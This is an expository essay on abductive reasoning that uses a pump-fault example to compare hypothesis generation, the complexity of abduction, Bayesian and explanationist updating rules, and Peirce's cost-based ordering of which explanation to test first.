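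Language models can produce candidate explanations without a list or a set of building blocks made for the problem. A user describes a fault and asks for possible causes. The model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so repeating the question gives a variety of answers. These may include any explanation that people can put into words, and the model has learned from far more manuals and fault reports than a programmer could turn into rules.

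How much repetition helps depends on how often the model names the true cause. If it does so with probability q each time, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of n samples names it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of proposing a given cause in each sample, a hundred independent samples have an 87 per cent chance of including it. That falls to 1 per cent if the chance per sample is 0.01 per cent. Repeated sampling can therefore recover causes that the model rarely produces, but it helps little with those it almost never produces. A model may also suggest causes that contradict known facts, such as a tripped breaker when pump 2 is running. Designers can guard against this by checking its suggestions with a logic program or a simulator.

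### How hard the search can be

A program that may combine any of thirty hypotheses has more than a billion combinations to consider. In 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues defined the best explanation as the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data, and proved that finding it is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *The computational complexity of abduction* (1994), a book chapter on these results, attributes the difficulty largely to hypotheses that exclude each other, to cancellation of the kind that affects the hot motor, and to the demand for maximum plausibility. It also identifies a restricted class of problems that can be solved efficiently.

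Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied the logic-based definition in 1995, allowing B to be any theory built from true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". For such theories, even checking a proposed hypothesis H is hard, because it requires establishing that B and H can be true together and that O holds whenever they are. Eiter and Gottlob proved that deciding whether any explanation exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which puts it one level above NP in a standard classification of problems by difficulty. Pfandler, Rümmele and Szeider (2013) point out in *Backdoors to Abduction* that this result rules out any efficient general translation into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. Such a translation would have been valuable because engineers have built very powerful SAT solvers.

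The problem is still NP-complete even if B contains only Horn clauses, which include plain if-then rules like those in the pump program. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* shows that, if P ≠ NP, only one narrow kind of rule language allows an efficient algorithm. Roughly speaking, its rules can state only that two things always occur together or never do. The difficulty also depends on the task. According to *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, a program can sometimes generate an explanation quickly even though deciding whether any explanation includes a particular hypothesis, such as a worn bearing, is NP-hard.

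These theorems assume that the hypotheses are already on a finite list and that the program must give an exact answer. They show only that the worst cases are hard, so typical problems may be easier. For example, three possible faults have only eight combinations, which a technician could check by hand.

Larger problems may have a structure that makes them easier. Pfandler and colleagues illustrate this with a disappointing skiing trip. Precipitation brings rain or snow, warmth rules out snow, and either rain or an injury makes the skier sad. An injury would explain the sadness, and so would precipitation and warmth together. The only complication is the "or" between rain and snow, which disappears once the program considers the cases with and without snow separately. Variables that simplify a theory in this way form a backdoor. For a problem of size n with a backdoor of k variables, Pfandler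 and colleagues can translate abduction into SAT in time proportional to 2ᵏn². If k is small, the exponential factor stays small even when n is large.

Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, built a solver that repeatedly proposes the lowest-weight set of hypotheses not yet ruled out and looks for a counterexample, a situation in which those hypotheses are true but the observation is not. Every later proposal must include at least one hypothesis that is false in that situation. With half an hour for each problem, the best version solved 321 of 847 problems in one collection and 398 of 795 in another, compared with 245 and 389 for the best earlier solver. The problems came from optimisation benchmarks, not real faults, so these success rates are a poor guide to diagnosis. Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025), in *A Fine-Grained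 Complexity View on Propositional Abduction*, found algorithms that beat exhaustive search for some hard classes of abduction problems, along with evidence that others allow no such improvement.

Unless brains can do something that computers cannot, the hardness results apply to people as well as machines, and both have to rely on favourable structure in the problem or settle for answers that may not be the best. The results are therefore no reason to think that people can perform abduction and machines cannot.

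### The best of a bad lot

Even a perfect search fails if the true explanation is not among the candidates. Suppose the pump's controller, which sends the signal to run, has failed, but nobody listed this possibility. A technician finds that the breaker has not tripped and the inlet is clear. A program with only the original three faults will then conclude with certainty that the bearing is worn, which is false even though it follows correctly from the list.

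Van Fraassen warned in 1989 that inference to the best explanation may select "the best of a bad lot". The best available explanation is likely to be true only if the true one tends to be available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that assuming this means crediting people with a privileged ability to hit on the right hypothesis, and he thought it implausible that they have one.

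An obvious reply is to add the hypothesis that none of the others is true:

Hₙ₊₁ = ¬H₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Hₙ

The list now covers every possibility. Suppose the program gives "something else" a probability of 0.10 and scales the original priors down to make room. Still assuming exactly one fault, its probabilities change as follows:

| What the technician has found | Worn bearing | Tripped breaker | Blocked inlet | Something else |
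|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Breaker has not tripped | 0.33 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Inlet is clear as well | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The extra hypothesis keeps the program from assigning a probability of 1 to a bearing fault. If the bearing also turns out to be sound, the probability of "something else" rises to 1, and the technician knows to look further.

But "something else" gives no hint of where to look. A failed controller might make a flickering status light likely and a stolen cable might not, so "something else" has no definite likelihood until someone fills it in. It is also hard to rank as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of adding "neither is true" to a choice between special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. This option makes no concrete predictions, so it would rank low even if it covered an excellent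 theory that nobody had yet formulated. The 0.10 is also a guess, although the owner could improve it by checking how often past stoppages had unlisted causes. Some philosophers ask instead that the best explanation also be good enough, which would prevent some of these errors but would not supply the missing hypothesis.

A more practical remedy is to lengthen the list systematically. In Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, the program starts from a description of how the working system behaves and considers whether each component might be faulty. If the controller appears in the wiring diagram, the program considers it even if nobody has ever thought about how controllers fail. The program would still miss a cause outside the diagram, such as a visitor switching off the pump. A language model might well suggest both the controller and the visitor, but its list, like an experienced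 technician's, isn't guaranteed to be complete.

### Guessing well

Peirce thought that people have the kind of privilege van Fraassen found implausible. He said in 1903 that physicists could make "trillions of trillions of hypotheses", only one of them true, yet they come close to the right one within a dozen guesses. He argued that chance could not explain this, so people must have an instinct for guessing well. In a 1913 essay, he compared the power of reasoning to the instincts of ants and wasps.

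Picking one hypothesis out of a trillion trillion takes about 80 bits of information. Allowing a dozen guesses instead of one reduces this by less than 4 bits, so the physicist must start with the other 76. Instinct may provide some of them, but a trained physicist has also learned what earlier physicists found out, often from wrong guesses. The record of successful guesses is also less impressive if one counts the failures. Leverrier correctly predicted Neptune, but he also predicted Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Evolution could plausibly have made people good at guessing where a predator is hiding, but it is less clear why it would have made them good at guessing how atoms work.

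Peirce did not expect machines to have this head start. In "Logical Machines" (1887) he called every reasoning machine "destitute of all originality, of all initiative". Erik Larson defended a similar view in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argued that computers can perform deduction and induction, that neither amounts to abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction.

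In *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, a review of Larson's book in Mind Matters, William Dembski develops the argument with the example of documents missing from a bank's safety deposit box. A corrupt official, a relative or space aliens may have taken them, or the owner may have hidden them and then lost his memory. The possible hypotheses are endless, and new evidence that eliminates some will suggest others. People see at once that the bank official is a more relevant suspect than the local ice cream vendor. Dembski writes that nobody has any idea how to program relevance, and therefore how to program abduction.

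The argument had some force against logic programs and set-covering systems, whose programmers chose the possible hypotheses in advance. But it depends on the assumption that people have to program everything computers know. Without that assumption, computers might still be able to judge relevance even if nobody can write down rules for it. Dembski asserts the assumption too, and says that even the best Go programs need many hand-written rules and heuristics, which was already out of date. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules of the game and a search procedure.

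Language models have since undermined the argument where it seemed strongest, because they learn what is relevant without hand-written rules. A current model will readily suggest the bank official when asked about the missing documents, so training has given it the kind of head start in guessing that Peirce attributed to instinct.

A defender of Larson could reply that the model gets its sense of relevance from the people whose writing it was trained on. That is largely true, but technicians also learn from teachers and manuals. The reply is stronger for a kind of fault that nobody has ever described. Only tests on unfamiliar problems and the record of discoveries made with AI can show how far that sense of relevance extends.

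Larson was right that there is no general theory of abduction. Pfister (2025), in *Towards a Conditional Theory of Abduction as a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that philosophers have defined abduction only to a limited extent and that the few attempts to formalise it come from AI research. Engineers can therefore build a system that usually proposes relevant hypotheses without being able to say what makes a hypothesis relevant, and they cannot predict which faults the system will overlook.

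## Ranking the candidates

Suppose the technician is considering only the original three faults, and a neighbour reports that the pump made a grinding noise just before it stopped. Suppose also that, according to maintenance records, the likelihood of this noise is 0.8 if the bearings are worn, 0.3 if the inlet is blocked and 0.1 if the breaker has tripped. The technician can then combine these likelihoods with the priors to rank the faults. Philosophers disagree about whether a hypothesis should also rank higher for explaining the noise well.

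### Bayes' rule and a bonus for explaining

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ [P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)]

Nothing in the formula refers to explanation. Van Fraassen sketched a rule that would bring it in, and Igor Douven later made the rule precise and defended it. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, sets out Douven's version. Before dividing by the total, the reasoner adds a fixed bonus to the product for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, or splits the bonus if several hypotheses tie. A worn bearing gives the noise its highest likelihood. If that makes it the best explanation, a bonus of 0.05 has the following effect:

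| | Worn bearing | Tripped breaker | Blocked inlet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the noise | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Posterior by Bayes' rule | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Product with bonus | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Posterior with bonus | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 1 |

Both rules move the worn bearing from last place to first, but Douven's, known as the explanationist rule, makes the technician more confident in that explanation. *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (Douven and Schupbach, 2015) treats Bayes' rule as a limiting case of this kind of abduction, in which the bonus is zero.

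### Van Fraassen's dilemma

In 1989 van Fraassen posed a dilemma for all such rules. A rule that always agrees with Bayes' rule is redundant. If a rule sometimes disagrees, a bookmaker who knows it can offer its user a series of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Van Fraassen had learned the betting argument from David Lewis, who presented it in a Princeton seminar in the 1970s.

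Imagine a program that uses the explanationist rule and accepts any bet that is fair by its current probabilities. Before it learns whether the pump made a noise, a bookmaker proposes two deals:

1. The program sells the bookmaker, for £53.33, a ticket that pays £100 if the bearing is worn. They cancel the sale if there was no noise.
2. The program buys, for £2, a ticket that pays £6.67 if there was a noise.

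Both prices are fair, because the program starts with a probability of 0.30 for a noise and of 0.533 for a worn bearing given a noise. If there was a noise, the program adds its bonus, values the first ticket at £60 and buys it back at that price. It loses £6.67 on that ticket and collects £6.67 on the second, so it has lost the £2 it paid for the second ticket. If there was no noise, the first deal is cancelled and the second ticket is worthless, so the program again loses £2. Its loss is the same whether or not the bearing is worn. A program that used Bayes' rule would still value the first ticket at £53.33 after a noise, and the bookmaker would have no sure profit.

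Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied in the early 1990s that other benefits may outweigh such a loss. Technicians are unlikely to encounter this bookmaker, and a rule that finds faults sooner might be worth the risk.

In one of two further replies, Douven argued in 1999 that coherence belongs to a whole package of rules, including rules for making decisions, so a reasoner who foresees the loss can refuse the last bet. Pettigrew answers that a reasoner who maximises expected utility will still accept it. After a noise, the program values the ticket at £60, so buying it back for £59.99 looks worthwhile even if it remembers the earlier deals.

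Douven also pointed out that a reasoner can change its priors so that Bayes' rule gives the same posteriors as the explanationist rule. But if the program keeps the overall probability of a noise at 0.30, it must start by assuming that 83 per cent of worn bearings grind, although the recorded figure is 80. Pettigrew objects that such priors conflict with known chances, and that switching to them without new evidence exposes the program to a sure loss after all.

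Pettigrew's main argument is about the expected payoff of decisions and does not need a bookmaker. Suppose replacing the bearing costs £57 and saves £100 if the bearing is worn. After the noise, the program assigns a probability of 0.60 to a worn bearing, which gives an expected gain of £3, so it replaces the bearing. By its initial priors and likelihoods, the probability is only 0.533 and the replacement loses £3.67 on average. Judged by those initial probabilities, the program's later decisions should therefore follow Bayes' rule. Pettigrew uses a theorem by Brown to show that no other rule has a higher expected payoff than Bayes' rule, whichever prior is used to calculate it.

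This argument is more persuasive than the betting argument because ordinary repairs can expose the fault. But it relies on the reasoner's own prior to assess each rule, and that prior may be badly wrong about the world. A defender of the explanationist rule can still hope it does better in practice, which a computer can test.

### Simulations of the two rules

In Pettigrew's description of Douven's simulations, an urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, which gives eleven hypotheses about the number of violet ones. For each possible mixture, the computer ran 1,000 sequences of 500 draws, recording each ball's colour and replacing it before the next draw. One simulated learner updated by Bayes' rule and the other by the explanationist rule, both starting from equal priors. Douven found the draw at which each learner was most likely to give the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9 for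 the first time. For every mixture, that draw came earlier under the explanationist rule. The result was the same when he counted only crossings after which the probability stayed above 0.9.

Pettigrew doubts that this measure is worth much. He imagines a learner that waits for ten draws, becomes certain that the urn contains exactly as many violet balls as it saw in those draws, and never changes its mind. This learner is most likely to get the answer right at the tenth draw, so it beats both serious rules on Douven's measure, even though its method is a terrible way to learn.

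Douven argues for speed by pointing out that a researcher would want to announce a new medical treatment before competitors do. But someone who gains by acting early can act on a lower probability. If every idle hour costs the pump's owner a lot of money, the technician should perhaps start work on the bearing at a probability of 0.53, without first raising it to 0.60.

Douven also compared the learners' accuracy using the Brier score. This adds up the squared differences between a learner's probabilities and the truth (1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. He ran sequences of 1,000 draws and compared the learners at five points in each. For every mixture and at every point, the explanationist was more likely to have the better score. But Bayes' rule did better on average, because the explanationist lost by wider margins than it won by.

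The pump shows how both results can hold. These are the Brier scores after the noise:

| If the true fault is | Bayes' rule | Explanationist rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Tripped breaker | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Blocked inlet | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Average, weighted by the Bayesian posteriors | 0.598 | 0.605 |

The explanationist rule is more accurate if the bearing is worn, which has a probability of 0.53, and less accurate otherwise. Douven holds that someone may reasonably care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to choosing a drug with three equally likely outcomes, two of them slight improvements and the third a disaster. He also relies on the theorem that, for any prior combined with a rule other than Bayes', there is another prior which, combined with Bayes' rule, has better total accuracy in every possible case, not just on average.

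Because Douven ran every mixture equally often and gave his learners equal priors, Bayes' rule was almost bound to win on average. If most real urns held balls of nearly one colour, the explanationist rule could win on average instead, since its advantage was greatest for such urns. A learner who knew this could build it into the priors and keep using Bayes' rule, but one who didn't might still benefit from the explanationist rule's bonus.

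In 2017 Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers gave each member of a group an urn with the same mixture. After drawing and updating, the members learned one another's probabilities and averaged them with their own. The explanationists did better than the Bayesians on every measure of accuracy that Douven and Wenmackers considered reasonable. Pettigrew defends Bayes' rule for groups as well. A thorough Bayesian would treat a neighbour's opinion as further evidence rather than average it in, so the experiment compared two methods that each combined an updating rule with averaging.

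De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors for the estimation of economic agent-based models*, compared the rules in a simulated stock market whose traders switch among four strategies. Their hypotheses were 289 possible settings for one of the strategies, and they ran the market 10,000 times under each to estimate the likelihoods. They then treated five of the settings in turn as the true one, in each of two versions of the market, and scored each rule separately on the probabilities it gave the settings and on its forecasts, which made 20 comparisons. A rule that scores hypotheses by P(E | H) × P(H | E) did best in 15 of them but came last in some of the others. Bayes' rule did best in 3.

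The margins were mostly small. In each case, all the rules gave the highest probability to the same hypothesis, so they were equally good at picking a single explanation, and that hypothesis was true in only two cases out of ten. With equal priors, the winning rule amounts to squaring the likelihoods before normalising, which gives much more extreme probabilities than Bayes' rule. In the pump example, it would give the worn bearing a probability of 0.80. More extreme probabilities help when the evidence is typical of what the true hypothesis would produce, and the evidence in each case was the outcome that the true setting made most probable. De Pretis and colleagues have yet to try the rules on real data, where the evidence may be less typical.

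### Whether the aim decides the rule

These results give a reasoner who wants accurate probabilities good reason to use Bayes' rule with the best priors available. A reasoner who wants to be closer to the truth than a rival on most occasions, even if only slightly, has some reason to prefer the explanationist rule.

Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, argues that the aim also determines what counts as evidence for a hypothesis. Suppose the owner has several formulas for predicting the level of the reservoir, all of them approximations, and wants the one with the smallest worst-case error because one large error could lead to a flood. The formula with the highest likelihood may not be the safest, so Vassend would replace the likelihood with a measure that suits the goal. He derives two general rules for combining such a measure with a prior, and both Bayes' rule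 and a version of Douven's are special cases of one of them.

The ranking therefore depends partly on the owner's aim, which determines whether to score the formulas by their probability of being true or by their worst error.

### The loveliest and the likeliest explanation

So far the best explanation has been the one with the highest likelihood, but "best" can mean other things. Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable one, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. It is very probable that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", but this explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory may tie together dozens of puzzling events but be very improbable. Lipton argued that inference to the best explanation has to mean inference to the loveliest, since people don't need to be told to believe whatever is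 most probable, and that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

Van Fraassen objected that a better explanation must be more informative, and that a more informative theory cannot be more probable. He is right when one theory extends another. "The bearing is worn because its seal leaked" explains more than "the bearing is worn", and cannot be more probable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rival theories seldom extend one another. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, so it is unclear in what sense one has more ways of being false than the other. Yet most physicists consider special relativity the better explanation.

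*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) shows that the most probable hypothesis can be a poor explanation. A bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 land heads 90% of the time and one lands tails 90% of the time. A coin drawn at random is tossed and lands tails. It is still probably one of the 99, with a posterior probability of 0.92, although such a coin seldom lands tails. The tails-biased coin would explain the result far better, but its posterior probability is only 0.08.

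They propose to keep two numbers for each explanation. One is its prior. The other is its explanatory power, P(E | H) / P(E), which measures how much more probable it makes the evidence. One explanation is better than another only if it does at least as well on both numbers and better on one. The pump's three faults then have no order at all:

| | Worn bearing | Tripped breaker | Blocked inlet |
|---|---|---|---|
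| Prior | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Explanatory power | 2.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the two numbers gives the Bayesian posterior. Chajewska and Halpern think this loses information, and they leave the user to decide which number matters more. That seems right if the user wants to understand the stoppage, but a technician who has to choose one repair still needs the product.

A statement can be highly probable given the evidence without explaining it. Someone who sees wet grass in the morning may conclude that it rained overnight. The wet grass explains their belief but not the rain, because wet grass does not cause rain. Given that it rained, "the grass is wet" is very probably true, so a program that searched for the most probable statement could offer it as the reason for the rain. Similarly, the grinding noise gives the technician a reason to believe that the bearing is worn but doesn't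 explain how it wore out. Bayes' rule will rank any list of hypotheses, so something else has to ensure that they are possible causes.

The ranking also depends on how finely the reasoner divides the possibilities. In an example that Chajewska and Halpern take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a patient with a certain symptom is healthy with probability 0.8 and has a fatal disease with probability 0.2. If healthy, the patient might take any of eight equally probable holidays next year. Good health combined with any particular holiday has a probability of only 0.1, so the fatal disease becomes the most probable single possibility. Likewise, if the technician distinguishes four equally probable kinds of bearing wear, each has a posterior of about 0.13, and the blocked inlet ranks first at 0.30. A technician deciding which panel to open should treat the four as one fault, while someone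 ordering a replacement part may need to separate them.

### What the virtues contribute

Philosophers usually describe loveliness as a combination of explanatory virtues such as simplicity. But Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, argues that the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence can differ from the one that has most of the virtues, so nobody can always favour both.

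Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, try to find the virtues inside Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum. For a hypothesis H and a set of facts x₁ to xₙ, written together as x, and leaving out a constant,

log P(H | x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | H) + log [P(x | H) / Π P(xᵢ | H)] + log P(H)

The first term, descriptiveness, measures how well hypothesis H predicts each fact separately. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better H predicts the facts together than it would if they were independent. The prior covers simplicity and whatever else the reasoner can judge before seeing the facts. Suppose 80 per cent of worn bearings grind, 50 per cent overheat the motor, and none overheats it without grinding. If noise and heat were independent, a worn bearing would produce both with a probability of 0.4, but the actual probability is 0.5. Co-explanation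 is the ratio of the two, 1.25.

Each term in this sum counts exactly once, so a reasoner who only wants the truth should not give any virtue extra weight. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists do this by overrating co-explanation relative to simplicity. Tania Lombrozo's 2007 experiments showed another distortion: people sometimes grossly overestimate the probability of simpler explanations. Other experimenters asked people why a woman named Lois painted her nails in the shower. People tended to prefer the explanation that she feared spilling polish on her antique bathroom rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, which would also predict many things about her that nobody had observed.

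A simple explanation is also easier to remember, apply and teach. An owner who wants a rule of thumb for new staff may reasonably prefer a simple account of the pump's failures to a slightly more accurate one. To make that choice, a program needs information about how much accuracy the owner would give up for simplicity. The owner can state this as part of the goal, and the program can then weigh the two without treating either as an end in itself.

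If the aim is truth, the reasoner still has to choose the priors. Lipton proposed that explanatory considerations should guide this choice, so that better explanations start with higher priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this advice as hard to apply. Many Bayesians accept any priors that obey the laws of probability, and a person could happen to give the best explanations high priors for no reason. It is not clear whether Lipton would want this person to do anything differently.

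Jonathan Weisberg made a more definite proposal in 2009, suggesting that explanatory considerations could favour some ways of dividing up the possibilities over others. The division matters under a traditional principle that gives rival hypotheses equal priors when there is no reason to favour any of them. With three faults, each gets a third, but if the technician first divides them into electrical and mechanical faults, the breaker gets a half and the other two a quarter each. Weisberg admitted that he could not say exactly how explanatory considerations would do this, and the reasoner might also have overlooked a better division. Other theorists would base priors on the length of the shortest computer program that generates a hypothesis's predictions.

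A more modest view, which Dellsén shares, is that thinking about explanations helps people approximate probabilities they could not otherwise estimate. A technician without records might struggle to say how likely a worn bearing is to cause grinding. But by imagining metal rubbing on metal, they can tell that it is much more likely to do so than a tripped breaker. Thinking about explanations does seem to help in this way, though a reasoner who already had good figures would not need it.

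### Does explaining add any evidence?

William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and X the statement that H would explain O if both were true. They claim that once a reasoner knows O, learning X makes no difference:

P(H | O & X) = P(H | O)

Suppose the technician knows from long records that 53 per cent of pumps that grind and then stop have worn bearings. An engineer then says that a worn bearing would explain the noise. On Roche and Sober's view, the probability that the pump has a worn bearing should stay at 0.53, because the records already reflect any connection between worn bearings and grinding.

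Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that explanatoriness can matter even when it leaves the probability unchanged, by making that probability more resilient. Two technicians might both start with a probability of 0.53 that a grinding pump has a worn bearing, one relying only on a short record of past cases and the other also understanding how worn metal grinds. If the next three grinding pumps have unworn bearings, the first may revise the figure sharply, while the second has reason to treat the three as unusual. Roche and Sober defended their original claim the same year. They can accept that the second technician's figure is more stable and still deny that stability is evidence that this pump's bearing is worn.

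Roche and Sober's argument works best when the reasoner already has reliable frequencies. A technician who encounters a grinding pump for the first time, and then learns that worn bearings cause grinding, should raise the probability that this pump's bearings are worn. Roche and Sober could fairly reply that the technician has only learned a likelihood. But people and machines often face faults that nobody has kept records of, and knowing what would explain a fault is then one of the few ways to estimate a likelihood. Their argument is therefore much stronger against giving explanatory hypotheses a bonus when the probabilities are already good than against using explanations to estimate probabilities in the first place.

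John Norton doubts that explanation does even this much in science. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he examines well-known cases of inference to the best explanation and finds no special explanatory power in them. Typically the successful hypothesis fits the evidence, while its rivals either contradict the evidence or need further assumptions that no evidence supports, which Norton calls evidential debts. The discovery of the electron can be read this way. J. J. Thomson argued that cathode rays consist of charged particles, since they carry negative charge and bend in electric and magnetic fields just as such particles would. Any rival account of the rays would have needed extra assumptions to explain each of these results.

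The pump calculation partly supports Norton, since it doesn't use the word "explains". But a person who estimates the likelihoods by thinking about what a worn bearing would do is using the kind of causal knowledge that explanations contain. Norton can accept this, because he holds that particular facts about bearings justify the inference, rather than a general rule about explanation.

Even if Norton is right about evidence, people may still want explanations. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, holds that finding explanations is a distinct goal of science and that searching for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace it. A forecaster could predict the pump's stoppages from the noise alone, but an owner who wants to prevent them needs to know what wears out the bearings. A program working for that owner should rank its hypotheses about the cause and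 leave the noise off the list.

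## Deciding which explanation to test and when to accept one

After the grinding noise, Bayes' rule gives a worn bearing a probability of 8/15 (about 0.53), a blocked inlet 3/10 and a tripped breaker 1/6. It may still make sense for the technician to try the breaker first, even though it is the least probable explanation, because resetting it takes a minute and replacing a bearing takes most of a day.

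### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce returned to this kind of choice for decades. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes Peirce's "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879) as an economic model for selecting research projects, and suggests that it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce wanted to know how to gain the most valuable knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. In *Economy of Research* he observes that as knowledge of a subject becomes fuller and more precise, each further improvement adds less value and costs more. At some point further inquiry is no longer worthwhile, and on some subjects it may never be worth starting.

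Peirce later made economy the main standard for abduction. In passages that Nyrup discusses in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (2017), Peirce says that there are far too many hypotheses to test and that each test is expensive, so economy overrides everything else. The probability of a hypothesis matters only through its effect on economy. If a man claimed to be able to turn lead into gold, Peirce would reply, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold". But he also thought that improbability could sometimes count in a hypothesis's favour. For Peirce, the best hypothesis to take up is "the one which can be the most readily refuted if it is false", because a quick refutation clears the way for others.

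Peirce also compared inquiry to the game of twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the possibilities whatever the answer. Twenty questions that each halve the possibilities can pick out one thing from about a million. Choosing questions this way can conflict with the advice to start with the hypothesis that is easiest to refute. Testing a very improbable hypothesis usually gives the expected answer and leaves almost as many possibilities as before, while a question that halves them may take a lot of time or money to answer. Choosing between the two requires a way to weigh what a test may reveal against the time and money it takes.

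### Which hypotheses deserve pursuit

Nyrup turns Peirce's idea into a decision-theoretic model. Suppose someone has no settled view about a hypothesis H and pursues it. They may end up accepting it, rejecting it or still undecided, and the last outcome changes nothing. The expected gain from pursuit is then

P(H) × [P(accept | H) × g₁ − P(reject | H) × l₁] + P(¬H) × [P(reject | ¬H) × g₂ − P(accept | ¬H) × l₂]

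Here g₁ is the gain from accepting a truth, g₂ the gain from rejecting a falsehood, l₁ the loss from rejecting a truth, and l₂ the loss from accepting a falsehood.

Suppose a test always exposes a false hypothesis but confirms a true one only one time in five, and is otherwise inconclusive. If confirming a true hypothesis (g₁) and rejecting a false one (g₂) are each worth 1, the expected gain is 0.92 for a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 and only 0.60 for one with a probability of 0.5. The less probable hypothesis is more worth pursuing, as Peirce said it sometimes would be. But if rejecting a false hypothesis is worth only 0.1, the gains become 0.11 and 0.15, and the more probable hypothesis is the better one to pursue. So Peirce's advice is good only when learning that a hypothesis is false is valuable enough.

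The model can also cover hypotheses that someone already accepts. New doubts about such a hypothesis are a reason to investigate it, since they make it more likely that the hypothesis is false and that the person could find this out.

The basic model doesn't account for the fact that a false hypothesis can lead to a better one. Nyrup notes that Niels Bohr did not think his 1913 model of the atom was very likely to be true, but hoped it would help physicists discover how electrons are arranged around the nucleus. Many physicists later counted it a success that they could revise the model to deal with anomalies.

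Nyrup also leaves costs out of the basic model, because it is unclear how to weigh money and time against knowledge. He suggests treating the available resources as a fixed budget and choosing the set of hypotheses to test that has the highest expected gain within it. This avoids putting a price on knowledge, but someone still has to set the budget. The problem is easier for an owner who only wants a pump running again, because everything that matters to the owner can be measured in money.

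### The order of repairs

Suppose that resetting the breaker costs £20, clearing the inlet £150 and replacing the bearing £500, including labour. Each repair cures only its own fault, so trying one also tests the explanation behind it: the pump either starts or it doesn't. The technician carries on until it starts. The expected cost of each later repair is its price times the probability that the technician will get that far:

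| Order | First repair | Second repair | Third repair | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker, inlet, bearing | £20 | 5/6 × £150 = £125 | 8/15 × £500 = £267 | £412 |
| Bearing, inlet, breaker | £500 | 7/15 × £150 = £70 | 1/6 × £20 = £3 | £573 |

Testing the explanations in order of probability costs about £160 more on average, so the technician should start with the breaker, even though resetting it has a five in six chance of doing nothing.

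The general rule is to divide the cost of each attempt by its probability of success and start with the lowest result. This gives £120 for the breaker, £500 for the inlet and about £938 for the bearing. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) give a short proof in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, which dates from the late 1980s. Swapping two neighbouring attempts, j and k, with costs c and probabilities p, does not affect the cost of the others. Trying j first saves the cost of k whenever j is the fault, an expected saving of pⱼ × cₖ, while trying k first saves pₖ × cⱼ. So j should come first if cⱼ/pⱼ is lower than cₖ/pₖ, and a swap will improve any order that breaks this rule.

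The order of testing also depends on how likely each cause is. If the breaker had only a 1 per cent chance of being the cause, its figure would be £2,000 and it would be tested last, even though the test is cheap.

Kalagnanam and Henrion tried the rule on motorcycle engines. For each of five symptoms, two experienced mechanics said in what order they would check the possible causes, how long each check would take and how probable each cause was. (A third refused to give any rules, saying he could find the fault by looking and listening.) With each mechanic's own estimates, the rule reduced the expected time to find the fault by an average of 14 per cent. For example, one mechanic thought an air leak was the most probable cause of poor idling, at 53 per cent, and that checking for one would take 15 minutes, yet he put that check third. Moving it to first place cut the expected time from 50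 minutes to 32.

These were calculations, not timed repairs, but the rule kept its advantage even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. One mechanic was persuaded, but the other preferred his own order because it followed the chain of causes through the engine.

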